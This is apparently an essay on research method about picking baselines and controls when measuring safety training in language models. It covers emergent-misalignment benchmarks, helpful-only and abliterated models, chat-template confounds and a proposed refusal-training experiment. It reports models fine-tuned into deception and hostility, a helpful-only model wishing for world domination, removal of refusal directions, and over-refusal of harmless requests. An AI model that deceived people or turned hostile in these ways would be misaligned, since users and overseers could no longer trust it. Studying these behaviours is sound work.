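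*Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) is an example of a careful baseline check. It examines methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. A baseline that used word frequencies and network links, and needed far less compute, came within 3 points of the best published language-model result, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks. But the published result was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where Podstawski could test the difference. Many of the gains were real, though often smaller than a reader might expect given the extra compute.

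He also read the code that several teams had released. One program took texts and their labels from files that were in different orders. A simple classifier scored 29.1% when he recreated the mistake and 80.9% with the correct order. Another paper's table contained 32 baseline figures identical to those in an earlier paper, with no statement that they came from there. Copying figures is risky because scores depend on the set-up. Two papers reported scores 12.5 points apart for the same method on the same split of the same data. An alignment researcher who takes a default rate from someone else's paper runs the same risk.

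### Reasons for leaving the untreated model out

Authors sometimes have good reasons to omit a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues left prompted GPT-3 out of one test because customers had already written the requests in that test to work well with GPT-3. Bai and colleagues dropped a training stage, used for their earlier models, that teaches a model to behave as if it had a prompt. They had seen little benefit from it because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more.

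Cost is usually a weak reason to leave the untreated model out of a comparison, because that model already exists. In *Constitutional AI*, graders made 8,135 harmlessness comparisons among 24 versions of the models, or about 340 per version. Adding another version would have required roughly 340 more, and automatic scoring is cheaper than using graders.

Other controls can require a lot of computing. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), while the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60. A matched control that repeats the reinforcement learning with different feedback would add less than 2% to the computing used for pretraining. A retain-only model for something GPT-3 learned in pretraining would need the whole 3,640 again. A paper on unlearning can reasonably leave out a retain-only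 model, but leaving out the scores before unlearning is much less reasonable.

Base models can also be hard to test because they may reply with nonsense. Researchers can report nonsense separately from refusals, or make it rarer by including an example conversation in the prompt, as Ganguli and colleagues did in their 2022 red-teaming experiment. A technique applied late in post-training should be compared with the model from just before that stage rather than the base model, and that earlier model can hold a conversation.

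Researchers might also skip the comparison because they assume further training can only make a model safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 models against 56 jailbreak techniques, warns that post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may systematically weaken safety. A technique can therefore make a model less safe, and a high final score would hide this.

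The hardest obstacle for outsiders is access, because they can't measure the base model's default rate if a company releases only its finished model. Meta released both the pretrained and chat models presented in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Other teams could then compare them on their own tests, as Qi and colleagues did with the smallest Llama 2 model.

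## Which control answers which question

A released base model makes more comparisons possible, but it is the right control for only some of them. An experiment can show that a technique changed a model's default behaviour without showing that the safety content of the training caused the change, or that the change prevented any harm.

A large change in behaviour is no evidence that the change is useful, as Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) show outside language models in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning*. They gave 20,000 expert-labelled examples to reinforcement-learning agents that had stopped improving, and measured how much the agents' choices changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Examples suited to the task changed them by 0.80 and raised the success rate from 0 to 66%. Examples that didn't suit the task changed them by 0.83, but the success rate stayed at 0 in all 30 training runs.

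The table lists five claims that safety papers make, with the control each one needs.

| Claim | Control | A case that used it | What the control can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The technique changed default behaviour | The same model just before the technique | Latif and colleagues, at each stage of OLMo 3's training | Which ingredient caused the change |
| Training taught the model something new | The untreated model with a good prompt | Lin and colleagues' 671-word prompt | That no better prompt exists |
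| The safety content did it | A matched control | Tice and colleagues' two kinds of stories about AI | Whether a simpler technique would do as well |
| Unlearning removed knowledge | A retain-only model | Khan and colleagues | How well the method works on knowledge from pretraining |
| A guard prevented harm | The same system without the guard | *AgentBoundary* | How often real users would meet that harm |

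If a prompt makes the untreated model behave like the treated one, the behaviour was already latent before training. If every prompt tried fails, it becomes more plausible that training created the behaviour, but an untried prompt may still work.

### The same prompts with different answers

Researchers who study emergent misalignment need to rule out that any fine-tuning on the same prompts would have made the model misbehave on other subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built the EMERGE benchmark, which does this with matched controls. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets, which gave 104 models, and trained a control for each. For twelve of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones.

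The team tested every model for eight kinds of misbehaviour with a bank of 3,202 prompts, leaving out any on a subject that the model's training data covered. They compared each model with its starting point, which they call the base model, although its developer had already post-trained it. The measure is

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

where the rate is the share of answers that show the misbehaviour. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so half of the possible deterioration has happened. A negative shift means the model improved.

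| Average shift | Harmful datasets | Controls | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| All eight behaviours | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

The controls barely changed on average, so the bad answers caused the deterioration, and a before-and-after comparison would have been nearly right. It would have been less accurate for individual behaviours. Training on good answers made the models less deceptive, so the before-and-after figure of 0.429 understates the effect of the bad answers on deception by about a fifth. For hallucination, the comparison overstates the effect, since about a tenth of the deterioration also occurred with good answers.

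The formula makes some of the deception figures look dramatic. Gemma 4 31B was deceptive in 70% of cases before any fine-tuning, so a rise of only 12 points counts as a shift of more than 0.4.

The thirteenth dataset contains insecure code. Its control contains secure code, but the two share less than 5% of their prompts. On Ministral 3 14B, this control produced a shift of 0.275, whereas no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suspect that part of the shift comes from training on code in general. Code training can't explain all of it, because the same control had little effect on the other seven models. Chance may also have played a part, because each combination had only one training run.

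A result of "no effect" means little unless the researchers also show that the training changed the model. Qwen3.8-27B's average shift was 0.001, but this may reflect ineffective training rather than resistance to bad data. When the team trained it on hallucinated answers, it didn't hallucinate any more than before, while Ministral's shift on the same check was 0.995. The check had only 23 questions. The team suggests that their fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched.

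### What to put in place of the safety data

Copying this design exactly would not work for a refusal dataset, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. A control trained on the same requests with the opposite answers would learn to comply. Suppose the untreated model is safe in 70% of cases, the refusal data raises this to 90%, and the compliance data lowers it to 20%. The two trained models are 70 points apart, but the refusal data produced only 20 of those points.

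Harmless requests with ordinary answers, matched in number, length and format, are a more neutral replacement. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, a study of models trained to comply with everything, includes such a control. Models trained on the same amount of harmless data instead of the compliance examples still refused most harmful requests, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the change in the models trained to comply.

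Fine-tuning on ordinary answers can itself make a model more harmful, though. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tuning on everyday questions with answers written by people and with answers the model had generated itself. The human answers made the models much more harmful, whereas the models' own answers had only a slight effect, even after long training. New content seems to cause most of the increase in harmfulness. If a refusal dataset also brings new content, a before-and-after comparison may understate what the refusals contribute, because they first have to offset that increase. Using both kinds of answers as controls would show how large the increase is.

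Controls should also match how often models see each document. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that received 500 million tokens of either safety text or web text late in pretraining. The safety collection held only 219 million tokens, so the models trained on it saw each document more than twice. Another version, trained on a single pass through the collection, still showed most of the original effect. This rules out repetition as the main cause, but that version saw less than half as many tokens at this stage, so it no longer matches the web-text models in amount of training.

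Matched controls can also isolate the effect of one part of a safety dataset. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests fixed and varied the responses, which normally open with a stock refusal and then give a reason.

| Llama-3.1-8B, response to harmful requests in training | Complies with harmful requests (AdvBench) | Complies with harmless requests that sound harmful (XSTest) |
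| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Refusal and reason | 2% | 39% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4% | 80% |

Adding the stock refusal to the reason did not measurably improve safety on AdvBench, and it lowered helpfulness on XSTest by 32 points. On a different set of harmful requests, the refusal helped a little, lowering compliance from 6% to 2%.

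These figures show which responses to choose, but not how much safety the 256 examples added, because every row includes them. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* similarly compares safe-completion training with refusal training. Human reviewers gave the two models similar safety scores (0.90 and 0.87) and preferred the safe-completion model's helpfulness (a win rate of 0.53 against 0.30). A developer can use these results to choose between the methods without knowing what either adds to a model with no safety training.

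### Chat templates as a hidden difference

The input format can also differ between two models. A chat model normally receives each request inside a chat template, which marks whose turn it is, while a base model usually gets the raw text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, examined how this difference affects comparisons of internal activations, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and their chat versions.

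He gave each pair of base and chat models 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with and without the template, and compared the activations in four ways. Suppose the activations for a harmful request were a single number: 1 in the base model with raw text and 4 with the template, and 3 in the chat model with raw text and 9 with the template.

- The naive comparison subtracts the base model with raw text from the chat model with the template: 9 − 1 = 8. This mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template.
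- The template-controlled comparison gives both models the template: 9 − 4 = 5.
- The within-aligned comparison uses only the chat model, with and without the template: 9 − 3 = 6. This measures formatting alone.
- The difference-in-differences comparison takes the template-controlled 5 and subtracts the same difference averaged over harmless requests. If that average is 3, the change specific to harmful requests is 2.

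Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so Nakamura measured how many separate directions it takes to account for 95% of the change, which he calls the *effective rank*. If training pushed the activations for every request the same way, the effective rank would be 1. In the naive comparison it was about 46 for Llama and 34 each for Gemma and Qwen. With the template on both sides of the comparison, it fell to 12, 17 and 16 respectively, so the naive figures were 2.0 to 3.9 times too high. Effective rank measures how widely the internal change spreads, so the lower figures don't mean that chat training changed the models' behaviour by only a quarter to a half as much as researchers had thought.

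Matching the template was not enough to find the direction linked to refusal. Nakamura measured how similar the main direction of each change was to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For Llama, the similarity was 0.32 in the naive comparison, 0.34 with matched templates and 0.77 with difference-in-differences. Difference-in-differences gave 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen. Some of this agreement is built in, because difference-in-differences and the method of Arditi and colleagues both subtract harmless requests from harmful ones. Difference-in-differences also removes whatever the base model already had.

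To check that the directions affect behaviour, Nakamura removed the three main directions of the template-controlled change from the middle layers of each chat model. As a control, he removed three random directions from the same layers.

| Harmful requests refused | Nothing removed | Three main directions removed | Three random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 97% | 80% | 94% |
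| Gemma | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen | 96% | 54% | 95% |

The random control tests whether any damage to the middle layers would stop a model from refusing, and it rules this out for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, the gap is only 14 points with three directions, but 77 points with twenty (10% against 87%).

The control is still a weak test, because three random directions out of several thousand usually carry very little of a model's activity. The main directions carry a lot, so removing them disturbs the model far more. Removing equally active directions unrelated to refusal would be a harder test.

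Formatting is also a problem in tests of behaviour. Giving both models the template is unfair to a base model that can't handle it, such as Gemma 2's, but giving the base model raw text mixes the effect of formatting with the effect of training. The practical answer is to run both models in both formats. The choice of format hardly matters if the chat model is 30 points safer in one and 28 in the other, but if the figures are 30 and 5, the paper has to report both.

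### Base models, helpful-only models and models with refusal removed

Researchers disagree about whether a base model's output should count as an answer. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas argue that it often shouldn't. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, which include wrong answers as well as correct ones. Good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistake, and Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas found such passages in an open pretraining corpus. A base model that answers wrongly may be continuing a similar text. The researchers compare drawing conclusions from its mistakes to training a program to classify tumours and then grading it on how well it identifies the patients' gender.

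Their argument is about reasoning, but it also applies to refusal. A base model that writes "I can't help with that" may be continuing a story in which someone declines, and one that writes bomb instructions may be continuing a thriller. This would help explain why Pythia refused so much more often when the prompt described a polite assistant. On this view, a base model has no default refusal rate, because the rate depends on the prompt.

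The objection is weaker when the claim is about harm. If a developer wants to know how much switching from the base model to the chat model will reduce the amount of dangerous text people get, the base model's dangerous text counts, whatever text the model was continuing. The objection matters more for claims about what a base model can do, or about refusal training specifically.

A helpful-only model avoids this problem because it is trained to follow requests, but outside researchers can rarely get one. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* that no public framework existed for training or evaluating such models.

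The term "helpful-only" also covers two kinds of model. Some have had no safety training, and others had it before their developers trained them to stop refusing. Suppose a model with no safety training refuses 40% of harmful requests, one trained to stop refusing refuses 2%, and the finished model refuses 95%. The measured effect of refusal training is 55 percentage points against the first model and 93 against the second. The larger figure includes refusals that the model would have made without refusal training.

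Existing helpful-only models have other flaws as controls. In *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, which would make refusal training look less effective than it is. Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, suggested crimes to users and wished for world domination, so using it as the control in a broad test of alignment would make safety training look more effective than it is. Both models also tended to express regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o was a milder case. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it scored 7% for misalignment before the experiment began, and fine-tuning on harmless human-written data sometimes raised that score as much as threefold.

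An easier substitute to obtain is an *abliterated* model, a chat model from which someone has removed the refusal direction. *Who Pays More for Safety?* uses abliterated versions of four large models to measure how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages. They suit that purpose because they keep most of the original's abilities and anyone with the weights can make one. They are a poor choice for measuring the effect of refusal training, because the removal can suppress refusals that the base model would have produced, as it did in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. The default rate then looks lower than it was.

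Plaut ran into the opposite problem, starting models that had already had safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether later training for helpfulness undoes safety training in agents that use tools. He used four chat models and took a copy trained only for helpfulness as his baseline. The share of the safety gain that survives is

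(safety first, then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only)

where each term is a safety score from 0 to 3. If helpfulness alone gave 1.0, safety alone 2.5 and both in turn 2.2, the share would be 1.2/1.5 = 80%. Plaut's result was 84%. His baseline removes the general effect of helpfulness training, which the chat model alone could not do. It isn't free of safety training, however, and it had one round of training where the sequence had two.

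The most promising control is a base model that has learned to follow instructions from harmless material alone. The team behind *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* trained several base models on nothing but harmless maths transcripts. The models then followed instructions on other subjects, and some of them often refused harmful requests. This largely answers the objection that base models aren't trying to answer, since these models were answering and still refused. It also means that a refusal paper built on such a model should expect a default rate well above zero. (The refusals may still come from chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data.)

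### A minimal design for a refusal-training paper

A paper that introduces a new refusal dataset could use four arms. All of them start from one model that follows instructions but has seen no safety data in post-training:

- the untreated model as it is;
- the untreated model with a page of written safety instructions;
- a matched control, trained on harmless requests with ordinary answers, equal to the refusal dataset in number, length and format;
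- the treated model, trained on the refusal dataset.

The researchers train the matched control and the treated model five times each, using the same five random seeds for both. Wu and colleagues treat the training run as the statistical unit, which also makes sense here because the same chance variation in training affects all of one model's answers. Even 10,000 answers from one run therefore count as one independent observation.

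The test contains 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one that uses the same alarming words. For example, a request for how to poison a neighbour's dog is paired with one for how to tell whether a dog has been poisoned. Before testing, the researchers delete any request that also appears in the training data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, 196 of 1,000 prompts in one test set overlapped with the safety text, 185 word for word. The ten trained models and the two untrained arms get the same prompts in the same format and produce 12,000 answers in all.

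A judge model sorts each answer into declined, harmful, or failed, where "failed" covers both botched attempts and nonsense. EMERGE's judges don't count an answer as a refusal if it declines and then supplies part of the information, which is a useful rule for borderline cases. EMERGE discards incoherent answers, but a refusal paper should count them. Suppose an untreated model gives 30 refusals, 30 harmful answers and 40 pieces of nonsense. It is 70% safe if nonsense counts as safe and 50% safe if the researchers discard it, but it declines 30% of the time. Researchers should also check a sample of the judge's decisions from every arm.

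Here is one possible outcome, with the trained arms averaged over five runs.

| Arm | Harmful requests declined | Failed | Harmful answer | Harmless requests declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 62% | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Written instructions | 78% | 10% | 12% | 9% |
| Matched control | 58% | 13% | 29% | 4% |
| Treated | 88% | 5% | 7% | 10% |

The headline would be that the treated model is safe in 93% of cases. Its rate of harmful answers is 17 points lower than the untreated model's and 22 points lower than the matched control's. The second gap is larger because ordinary training made the model slightly worse. Compared with giving the model a page of instructions, the gain is only 5 points.

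The model also refuses harmful requests 30 percentage points more often than the matched control, and harmless requests 6 points more often. The difference-in-differences is 24 points, so most of the extra refusals are specific to harmful requests. Failures fell by 8 points, which means the model now refuses some requests that the control tried to answer and got wrong.

Before training anything, researchers should state what result would count as no effect. Wu and colleagues distinguish a detected change, a demonstrated absence of meaningful change, and an inconclusive result. The same three outcomes apply here. Suppose the researchers decide that a reduction in harmful answers of less than 5 points relative to the matched control is too small to matter. If the whole 95% interval for the reduction lies above 5, the dataset has a useful effect. If the whole interval lies below 5, the dataset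 has no useful effect. If the interval includes 5, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the five pairs of runs give reductions of 19, 24, 21, 25 and 21 points. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so the standard error is 2.4/√5, or 1.1. With only five pairs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of plus or minus 3 points. The 500 prompts are also a sample, which introduces a separate margin of roughly plus or minus 4. The combined margin is plus or minus 5, so the interval runs from 17 to 27 and the dataset passes easily.

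For the comparison with written instructions, however, the interval would run from about 1 to 9 points, so by the same standard the paper couldn't conclude that training is usefully better than a page of instructions.

A failed dataset might give reductions of 1, 3, −1, 2 and 0 points over five runs. The mean is 1, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 2 from the variation between runs. If the two arms disagree on 6% of 500 prompts, the choice of prompts has its own uncertainty of about plus or minus 2, and the combined interval runs from roughly −2 to 4. The researchers would have to report no useful effect, even if the treated model's safety score were 93%. With only 100 prompts, the interval would run from about −4 to 6, and they could report only that they don't know whether the dataset has a useful effect.

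A dataset can also fail because of a ceiling effect, for example if the matched control gives harmful answers to only 3% of the requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) starts its main experiments from abliterated models, which have to relearn refusal. On the ordinary chat models, its method's largest improvement over standard DPO was from 6.7% harmful answers to 3.8%, and in several tests standard DPO had already reached zero. Researchers studying refusal should therefore run the untreated model first and look for harder requests if it is already nearly perfect. They should also confirm that the treated model refuses new requests from the same source as its training data, since otherwise a null result may only mean that the training didn't teach it to refuse.
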